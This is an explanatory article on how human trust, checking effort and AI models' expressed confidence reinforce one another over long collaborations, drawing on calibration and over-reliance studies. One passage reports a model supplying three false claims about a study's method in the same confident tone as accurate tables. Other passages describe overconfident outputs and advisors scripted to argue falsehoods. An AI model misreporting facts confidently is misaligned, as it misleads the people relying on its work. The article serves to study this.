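# How human trust and AI confidence reinforce each other over long collaborations

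## What confidence, trust, reliance and checking mean

When a person works with an AI system for weeks or months, how much they trust it and how carefully they check its work both tend to change. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people operate machines, have described for decades how the two can feed each other. Someone who trusts a machine checks it less, so they miss more of its mistakes, and then trust it more because they have seen so few. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, add another factor that autopilots and factory controllers mostly lacked, because they answer in sentences that can sound confident whether or not they are true.

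### An analyst and her assistant

Suppose an analyst at an investment firm has an AI assistant draft her briefs on companies. Each week's briefs contain 100 figures that the assistant copies from company filings, and on average 4 of them are wrong, so the true error rate, q, is 4%. The analyst does not know q and starts out expecting it to be about 10%. That guess is her believed error rate, e.

In the first two weeks she checks every figure against the filing, which takes five hours a week. She finds four errors a week, fewer than she feared, and her trust rises. In weeks three and four she stops opening filings and skims the drafts for numbers that look odd. This catches about one error in four, so she finds one a week. In weeks five and six she reads mainly for wording and finds none. In week seven a client phones to say that the operating income in one brief comes from the wrong year's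 column.

By then roughly fourteen other wrong figures have gone out, though the client's was the first that anyone noticed. These are escaped errors, meaning errors that get past the human check and into use.

Those seven weeks show each link of the loop. The assistant wrote every figure in the same flat sentence, so its expressed confidence gave her no reason to stop at the wrong ones. Good early experience raised her trust. Trust, along with a full calendar, lowered her scrutiny. Lower scrutiny let errors through, and she counted each error she missed as a correct figure. Her apparent error rate, meaning the share of outputs she found to be wrong, therefore went from 4% to 1% to zero while q stayed the same, and that clean record raised her trust again. There may be one more link, though it is much more speculative than the others. As she stops questioning figures, more of the conversation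 consists of her accepting them, and the assistant might come to sound even surer.

In some weeks, chance makes the record look even cleaner. If the errors fall independently, an analyst who skims at this level will find no errors in more than a third of weeks (0.99 to the power 100 is about 0.37), compared with less than 2% of weeks under full checking.

### Confidence and calibration

Expressed confidence is how certain a model's output sounds, whether through numbers, words or tone. It can change without a change in accuracy. If the vendor updates the assistant so that it stops writing "approximately" and "appears to be", the drafts the analyst receives will sound more confident but contain the same four errors.

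An AI's tone can also stay the same while its accuracy varies within a single reply. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, while helping to write that paper, supplied accurate tables of results along with three false claims about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies in the account and went back to the source documents. This is only one anecdote, but Sánchez's position was very close to the analyst's.

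Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Say a model gives ten answers and puts 90% on each. If nine are right, the model is calibrated. If seven are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and if all ten are right it is underconfident by 10. (Ten answers don't settle much. A perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right in about 7% of such batches.) *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the exact condition. Let C be the stated confidence, and let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated when

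$$\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C,$$

so that 90% of the answers given at 90% are right, 60% of those given at 60%, and so on at every level. A cruder measure is the calibration gap, which ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compute as the average of confidence minus correctness:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i).$$

If seven of ten answers given at 90% confidence are right, the gap G is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A gap of zero doesn't prove calibration, because overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others.

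The gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy can be very large. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance was 62%, but it succeeded on about 10%. The gaps were smaller on work like the analyst's. Sánchez had six models answer questions from a folder of synthetic finance documents, as a junior analyst would. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 83% of the answers were right. Among the answers in which Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, its confidence averaged 94.5% and 95% were right. The grading program marked some correct answers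 wrong because of their format ("$8.4M" for "$8.4 million"), so GPT-5.6 Sol's real gap is probably somewhat smaller.

Calibration can get worse with no change in expressed confidence. If the assistant is given messier filings, it may still say 90% when it gets only seven in ten right instead of nine. An accurate model can also give poor confidence estimates. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded them by Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Five models did worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence, though several of those five were reasonably accurate.

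The analyst most wants to know which figures to look up, and she can't learn this from calibration alone. If q is 4%, an assistant that attaches 96% confidence to every figure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help her find the four wrong ones. For that she needs discrimination, meaning lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which the confidence signal is well calibrated, yet cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding more than half of the correct ones.

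### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Most of the vocabulary for the human side comes from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how this affects the people still doing it.

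Seven years later, Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* that a person's trust should match the machine's actual capability. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. In another, paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance, the aim in their subtitle, means relying on the machine where its capability warrants it. They also wanted trust to be specific. By that standard, an analyst who trusts the assistant on total revenue but doubts it on restated segment results has better trust than one with a single overall impression, even if their average levels of trust are the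 same.

Lee and See defined trust broadly, as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Describing the loop requires a narrower concept, a person's belief about how often the system is right. Lee and See's scheme would treat this as a belief that underlies trust, not as trust itself. Researchers measure it by asking people or infer it from their choices.

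Reliance is acting on the output, whatever one believes about it. The analyst may trust the assistant less after a colleague tells her it botched a brief last month, but she will still use its figures if her own brief is due in an hour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that affect reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and argue that trust scores do not reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. That seems right, though 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, whose reliance may follow their trust less closely than a professional's does in her own job.

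Scrutiny is the effort a person puts into checking an output. It is usefully measured as the chance of catching an existing error. The analyst's chance was close to 1 in the first fortnight and about 0.25 in the next. Scrutiny can change while trust and reliance stay constant. If her firm's compliance department starts asking for a page reference beside every number, she will open the filings again, but she will trust the figures as much as before and still use nearly all of them.

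Over-reliance is accepting wrong outputs that one could have rejected. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines it more broadly as accepting incorrect predictions, and defines under-reliance as rejecting correct ones. The narrower definition excludes errors that the person could not have caught. If the company itself misprinted a number in its filing, for example, the analyst who repeats it has not over-relied on the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a case that does count, in which a programmer accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to reject it.

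Heavy use is different from over-reliance. The software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) generally judged generated output sensibly, even as they used language models more and more for information. Over-reliance can also grow without any change in the person's behavior. If the assistant gets worse and the analyst keeps working as before, she accepts more wrong figures.

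### When checking less is correct

Suppose the analyst takes 3 minutes to open a filing, which always exposes an error if there is one, and a wrong figure that goes out takes 150 minutes of corrections and apologies. If q is the chance that a figure is wrong, a check saves 150 × q minutes on average. It breaks even at q = 2%, which is the checking threshold, q†. A 3-minute check saves an average of 6 minutes when q is 4%, but only 1.5 minutes when q is 1%, in which case she should skip it.

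If a new version of the assistant did bring q down to 1%, an analyst who stopped opening filings would be doing her job well. Lee and See allow that operators who watch imperfect automation only part of the time may be sensibly balancing the effort of monitoring against the chance of a failure. People can also check more than is worthwhile, and so can machines. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, had language models decide whether to trust. In one scenario, a test of a source cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models bought it.

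But high reliability does not always justify less attention. If the analyst lost 1,500 minutes to a wrong figure, her threshold would fall to 0.2%, and even the improved assistant would need full checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models a flight simulation in which operators handle several tasks at once. In that model, the best pattern of attention was the same however reliable the automation was.

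Checking less is justified when the true error rate has fallen below the threshold, but not when only the believed rate has. The analyst can't easily tell which has happened. Suppose q drops to 1% in week three and she keeps opening every filing, finding one error in 100 figures. If q instead stays at 4% but she skims and catches only one error in four, she also finds one error in 100 figures, even though checking less isn't justified in this case.

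She could have kept them apart by opening the filings for 25 figures picked at random. If she found one error, dividing by the 25 she checked, rather than the 100 she used, would give the correct rate of 4%. After a skim, she doesn't know how many figures she really checked, so she can't calculate the rate. Her first cut in checking was a mistake even on what she knew at the time, since she had just measured a 4% error rate against a threshold of 2%. Workload explains that cut better than misplaced trust does. The loop drove the later cuts, which are an example of drift, meaning a lasting change in trust, scrutiny or expressed confidence over many sessions that the system's accuracy does not justify.

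### What pushes the loop and what stops it

In a reinforcing loop, a change has effects that lead to a further change in the same direction. The loop doesn't have to continue forever, because it can settle early if the links between cause and effect are weak, and checking can't fall below zero. In a correcting loop, the effects work against the original change. Both loops affect how much the analyst checks. When she finds few errors, she trusts the AI more, checks less and so finds even fewer. When she finds an error, she trusts it less, checks more carefully and finds other errors if there are any.

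Seeing an error normally prompts correction, and this usually works, but people notice fewer errors when they check less. By week five, the analyst had stopped looking for the errors that would have made her more cautious. Lee and See described this problem two decades ago. They wrote that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, and so trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. They noted that distrust also reinforces itself. An operator who distrusts a system leaves it switched off, learns little about what it can do, and has no reason to trust it more.

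Errors that people notice can lower their estimates of a system's accuracy too far. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, had 107 people judge the output of a simulated face detector, image by image, over three rounds. The detector was right 80% of the time in every round, yet people rated it less accurate in the third round than in the first. When the researchers switched to a program that sorted textbook passages by subject, also with a constant 80% accuracy, people's estimates rose over the rounds. The researchers attributed the difference to the task, because a missed face is plainly a mistake, while which words best reveal a passage's subject is partly a matter of opinion. The face experiment shows that perceived accuracy can change while actual accuracy stays the same, but it took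 people only about eleven minutes, so it doesn't show what would happen over months of use.

Ground-truth feedback is information from a source other than the AI system that shows, after the fact, whether an output was right. It can arrive without the user looking for it, as when a program crashes, an auditor compares a brief with the filing, or a client phones about a mistake. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't count, because the answer comes from the same system that may have made the error.

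Ground-truth feedback can also mislead when it depends on somebody happening to notice an error. By week seven, the analyst has sent out about 700 figures and received one complaint. If she treats that as one error in 700, she will conclude that the assistant is nearly perfect and that she was unlucky. A better test is to draw fifty figures at random from the assistant's original drafts, before her corrections, and compare them with the filings. If the true error rate is 4%, the sample would contain two errors on average and would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one.

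## How a model's stated confidence changes what people accept

The loop begins when someone decides whether to use a single output. If the model's stated confidence doesn't affect that decision, it can't drive the loop, even if trust and checking strongly affect each other afterwards. Researchers have tested for this effect many times by showing people advice that sounds more or less certain and recording what they do with it.

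Nearly all of these experiments took one sitting, usually less than an hour, and most of the participants were recruited online. They can show that confidence changes what people accept, but they can't establish a feedback loop in which accepting more today leads to more trust and less checking next month.

### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 fairly hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone. Then they saw advice presented as an AI's, with a note that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and they could change their answer. The researchers had actually scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten. That 50% accuracy was still higher than the roughly 26% that people in a pilot study achieved unaided.

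On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence label matched the accuracy of its advice, with right advice labelled high confidence or wrong advice low confidence. On seven, the labels were reversed, and on the other five the AI was moderately confident. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it didn't.

Some of the harm came from confident wrong advice. The researchers measured automation bias among people who had solved a puzzle and then received wrong advice, dividing the number of times they gave up the right answer by the number of times they kept it. This ratio was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence, so people kept the right answer more often than not in both cases.

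Correct advice given hesitantly did at least as much damage. A similar index compares how often people who started out wrong rejected correct advice with how often they accepted it. The index was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident. People got most puzzles wrong on their own, so they had more chances to reject correct advice than to abandon a correct answer.

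The experiment is good evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about what happens when someone works with an overconfident AI. Everyone saw both kinds of label in the same sequence, so nobody worked with a consistently overconfident system. Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will gain a lot on the first set of puzzles and little on the second, and that seems to be most of what happened. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which may account for some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

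People also rated how useful the advice was on a four-point scale. Advice with a suitable label scored slightly higher than advice with an unsuitable one (2.21 against 2.09), which Fregosi and colleagues take as a sign that people partly noticed the mismatches. The gap between highly confident and slightly confident advice was much larger (2.48 against 1.87). People who choose an assistant by how useful it feels will probably choose a confident one.

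### Overconfidence that few people noticed

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which each person worked with one consistent system. In the first, 126 people identified whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, a task people get about 65% right alone. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group. The groups differed only in the confidence figure shown next to its answers, which averaged 60%, 70% or 80%. After ten practice photos, people filled in a survey about the AI and then judged thirty more photos. They never learned which answers were right.

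Only 26% of participants with the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right. The group switched to the AI's answers more often than the other groups did, including its wrong answers, and gained less from its help. A survey about trust would not have detected this, because the group's trust ratings were not significantly different from those of the other groups.

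For the second experiment, the researchers recruited another 126 people and gave them more help during practice. They told each person whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, showed whether each answer was right, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

| AI's average confidence (accuracy always 70%) | Switched to AI's answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Failed to take right advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
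|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, no help | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 70%, no help | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 80%, no help | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 60%, with help | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70%, with help | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80%, with help | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

(The rates can't all share a denominator, so it is safest to compare them down each column.)

With help, people accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Their trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before. They had learned that the AI's percentages were too high and apparently concluded that its answers were worse as well. It would have been better to subtract ten points from each percentage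 and otherwise use the advice as before. Ten practice photos weren't enough to teach them this correction, but people may learn it over many more trials.

People received all the help together, so the experiment doesn't show which part lowered trust. Feedback alone probably wasn't responsible, because people with the well-calibrated AI received the same feedback and trusted the AI about as much as before. The wording of the warning may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time. That 20-point gap is twice the real one.

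The real gap of ten points was not extreme. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured gap on Sánchez's finance questions was about 15.

### Borrowed confidence

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person answered 40 questions alone, 40 with an AI and then 40 more alone, stating each time how confident they were in their own prediction. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Half the participants were told after every question whether they had been right.

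For each stage s, the researchers took a person's average confidence in their own predictions and measured its distance from the AI's average:

$$D_s = |\bar{C}_s - 80.4\%|.$$

If D falls, the person's self-confidence has moved towards the AI's. The researchers call this confidence alignment. On average, D fell when the AI was introduced, and it was still below its starting level in the last 40 questions, which people answered without the AI. Some people's confidence fell towards the AI's, and others' rose towards it. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision or made it while the person watched.

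Feedback weakened the effect. Without it, D fell by 0.53 standard deviations while people worked with the AI and was still 0.41 below its starting level afterwards. With feedback, D fell by 0.32, and the remaining drop of 0.18 afterwards was too small to distinguish from chance. Feedback probably tied people's confidence to their own record, since they were right only about 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI.

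The experiment had no group that worked with a less confident AI, or with no AI at all. Most people were less sure than the AI, so practice could explain some of the shift by making them more confident. The researchers counter that some people's confidence fell, but that could also happen because people with unusually high scores on a first measurement tend to score lower on the next. The effect lasted through another 40 questions in a session of about half an hour, but it is unknown whether it would last until the next day.

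Confidence alignment may not strengthen the loop. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident about their own predictions but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence level made their calibration worse. When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration tended to reject more of its good advice and accept slightly less of its bad advice, probably because they were surer of themselves. That would make them rely on the AI less.

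People's confidence in their final answers, after seeing the AI's advice, probably matters more for the loop between trust and AI confidence, because someone whose confidence in a joint answer matches the AI's has little reason to check it. Confidence in final answers averaged within 3 points of the AI's, compared with 8 points for first answers.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People in these experiments had to choose an answer. At work they can often decline, as when the analyst leaves a figure out of a brief until she has found the filing. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, in which people could decline any question. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details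 that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

When no money was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people who could consult it declined between 1% and 6%. The 1% came from the last experiment, in which the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

Access to the AI also reduced the share of questions people got right from 27.5% to 9.2%, pooled over the experiments that later added money. Since people with the AI answered more questions and still got fewer right, some of them must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out. That is over-reliance in the narrow sense, because they could have done better by ignoring the advice. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

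Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer only if they had a better than even chance of being right. The results didn't match the researchers' prediction that money would make people decline more often, but less so when the AI was available. In the first of these experiments, money didn't clearly change how often people declined. In the other two, where a reminder of the stakes appeared with every question, money raised the share of questions that people with the AI declined from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7%. People without the AI declined about 40% when money was at stake.

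Financial incentives improved accuracy more. In the first of these experiments, they raised the share of right answers among people with the AI from 10% to 17%, and these people asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. Accuracy also rose in the other two experiments. So people had some doubts about the AI's answers and could act on them when given a reason to.

In that first experiment, people playing for money with the AI still did badly. They got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got 81% wrong, losing an average of about 38 cents over six questions. People playing without it lost about 8 cents, and declining every question would have cost nothing. Confidence also stayed high when money was at stake, at 74 with the AI compared with 38 without it.

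Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's deference can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But deferring may still have been a sensible decision, since nobody had told these people that the AI was bad at film details, and someone whose own assistant is usually right might reasonably have believed it. The researchers haven't tested whether people are as likely to give up answering "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. They also didn't vary how sure the AI sounded, so the experiments show the effect of having an answer available, not the effect of the AI's stated confidence.

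### Hedges, length and plain statements

The analyst's assistant, like most assistants, doesn't attach percentages to its sentences, but hedged wording still makes people more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

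In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. People gave the lowest estimates when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher ones when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and the highest when it wrote "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

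The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people could by reading the models' explanations. The researchers measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Most of the models' information about which answers were doubtful therefore did not reach readers.

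Knowing how confident a model is helps only people who can act on it. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the responses to explanations where the two agreed. People became better at estimating whether the model was right, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to improve on the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The analyst is in a much better position because she can look up a doubtful figure in the filing.

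Newer models still have this problem. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had people score how confident hedging phrases sound, from 0 to 100. They trained a small program to do the same and used it to score the wording of newer models. On one set of hard factual questions, the confidence in GPT-5 mini's wording differed from its accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points. Instructing the model to hedge when it was unsure reduced the gap to 34 points.

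Hedges can also mean different things to models and to people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign higher probabilities to hedging phrases than people do. If models also write this way, a model's "likely" would convey a lower probability to a person than the model assigns to it, making the model seem underconfident. This probably doesn't offset much overconfidence in practice, because models seldom hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier work in which models favoured decisive answers over admissions of uncertainty.

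The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited English speakers who were also fluent in French, German or Japanese. They showed participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's…", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants said they would rely on answers with strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

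When prompted to say how sure it was, GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese users, because bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese than when it was in English, perhaps because hedging is so common in Japanese that it signals little doubt.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, which gave 7.5% for English (0.66 × 0.113) and 11.7% for Japanese (0.79 × 0.149). The figures are rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia.

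People relied on plain statements with no confidence marker, such as "The answer is…", even more than on emphatic ones. This may be the most important finding for someone in the analyst's position. Models rarely add a marker unless asked. If an update removed "definitely" from her assistant's drafts, she might accept even more of its figures.

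## How people revise their trust with experience

An AI's overconfidence would do less harm over months of work if people learned to discount it. In Li, Yang and colleagues' photo experiment, ten practice rounds weren't enough for people to learn this. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), people did fifty rounds and saw the correct answer after each one, and most learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence.

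### Fifty rounds with the answer shown

Each of the 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was right. They found out immediately whether they had judged correctly, and earned a cent if they had. Looking at the dots didn't help, because the researchers had used equal numbers of each colour. The AI was right half the time, so participants could only beat chance by learning how its stated confidence related to its accuracy.

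One group worked with an overconfident AI, which typically stated about 88% confidence when it was right and about 50% when it was wrong. The best rule was to believe it only when its stated confidence was above roughly 75%. In the first ten rounds, this group judged the AI's answers correctly 55% of the time and believed 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten rounds, those figures were 87% and 19%. People with an underconfident AI improved about as much.

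Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short model. Let c be the AI's stated confidence and v the person's belief about the chance that the AI is right. The model converts both to log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and positive above it. Then

$$\operatorname{logit}(v_t) = b_t + w_t \operatorname{logit}(c_t).$$

The number b is baseline trust, and a higher b makes the person believe the AI more at every level of confidence. The number w is how strongly the person responds to differences in the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 is exactly as confident in a statement as the AI claims to be.

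On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. A stated confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94, so they would read it as 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.94 = 2.63, or about 93%. They would read 99% as about 98%, and 50% as about 65%. A typical newcomer would take a stated confidence of about 87% at face value, read lower ones as higher than stated, and discount higher ones only slightly. Individuals differed a lot, especially in w.

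After each round, the person compares what they expected with what happened. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is δ = g − v, and the person adjusts both numbers in proportion to it:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \operatorname{logit}(c_t).$$

The α's are learning rates, and they take different values after right and wrong answers. This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn to associate a signal with an outcome.

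Suppose the AI states 70%, which a newcomer reads as 77%. With the overconfident group's learning rates, the newcomer will read the next 70% as 69% if the AI was wrong and as 79% if it was right. Over fifty rounds, baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in this group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's individual judgments.

People did worse when the researchers reversed the signal, so that the AI was usually right when it sounded unsure and wrong when it sounded sure. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups. Non-learners were defined as those who judged the AI correctly in no more than 60% of the last twenty rounds. By the end, the average w of this group's non-learners was close to zero, so they had stopped using the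 AI's confidence but hadn't learned to trust the AI more when it sounded unsure.

The experiment shows that people can learn to correct for overconfidence, but it made this unusually easy. The overconfident AI was almost never wrong when it reported 90% confidence, because its errors clustered around 50%. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the higher confidence more than 99% of the time (before rounding). For the language models that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied, the same measure was 75% to 78% when calculated from the models' internal probabilities. If an assistant presents every figure in the same way, with no sign of how confident it is, the analyst can only learn how often it is wrong overall.

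### Five conversations without the answer

People learn much less when nobody tells them who was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again.

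The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or not. Over the first four conversations, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the person's original answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

| Experiment | Told the right answer each time? | Switched, advisor always right before | Switched, advisor right half the time | Switched, advisor always wrong before |
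|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People were less willing to follow an advisor with a bad record when they had ground-truth feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the advisor that had always been wrong.

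The first two experiments overstate how easily people give in, because the fifth question was one the person had been very unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment was a much harder test because the fifth question was the one the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer.

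People without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the advisor persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet people who had resisted the falsehoods were no warier of the advisor in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable. Similarly, an analyst could avoid an error by replacing an odd-looking number with one she remembers, yet not count the error against the assistant.

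Some people followed the advisor even though they recognised that it was unreliable. In the first experiment, people whose advisor had always been wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still switched to its answer in the last conversation.

### Does trust grow at all?

The same experiments challenge the loop's assumption that good experience raises trust. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, before GPT-5 had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it. After four correct answers in a row, it persuaded 90%, a difference small enough to be chance. Human advisors went from 50% to 51%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. If they are right, a clean record can't raise trust much.

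The comparison between 83% and 90% isn't quite fair, because the advisor was arguing for the truth in 80% of those first conversations but in only half of the last ones, and truth was somewhat easier to argue for. When the researchers compared conversations in which it argued for the truth about half the time, persuasion rose from 74% to 90%. They hadn't planned this analysis, and the rise was less clear when they used all the first conversations and adjusted for whether the advisor was arguing for the truth. The third experiment also gave one sign that persuasion grew without feedback. Persuasion by the advisor that was always right rose from 65% to 100% over the first four conversations, but the 100% figure rests on only 18 conversations.

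A bigger problem is that switching between two answers is a rough measure of trust. People who can't settle a question themselves will usually take an advisor's advice whether they think the advisor is right 90% or 99% of the time. The analyst's threshold for checking is a 2% error rate, so she should open every filing if she believes the error rate is 10% and none if she believes it is 1%. Her trust could therefore grow enough to change whether she should check without showing up in an experiment like this.

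The finding probably rules out a simple story in which people start out distrusting AI and slowly come to accept its answers. How often they think it is wrong could still change more slowly, but five short conversations in one sitting couldn't have shown much of that change.

### Why errors move trust more than successes

One error usually lowers trust by more than one success raises it. This needn't be irrational. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, compare people with an ideal learner who starts with a belief p₀ that the AI is right and gives that belief the weight of S past observations. After k successes and m failures, the ideal learner's belief is

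$$p = \frac{S p_0 + k}{S + k + m}.$$

If p₀ is 90% and S is 10, one success raises the belief to 91% and one failure lowers it to 82%. The failure has more effect because the learner expected it less. A person overreacts to that failure only if their trust falls below 82%.

On average, people seem to revise their trust in an AI too little after learning whether it was right. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 rounds, people learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. They changed their estimates about half as much as an ideal learner would have (a slope of 0.494).

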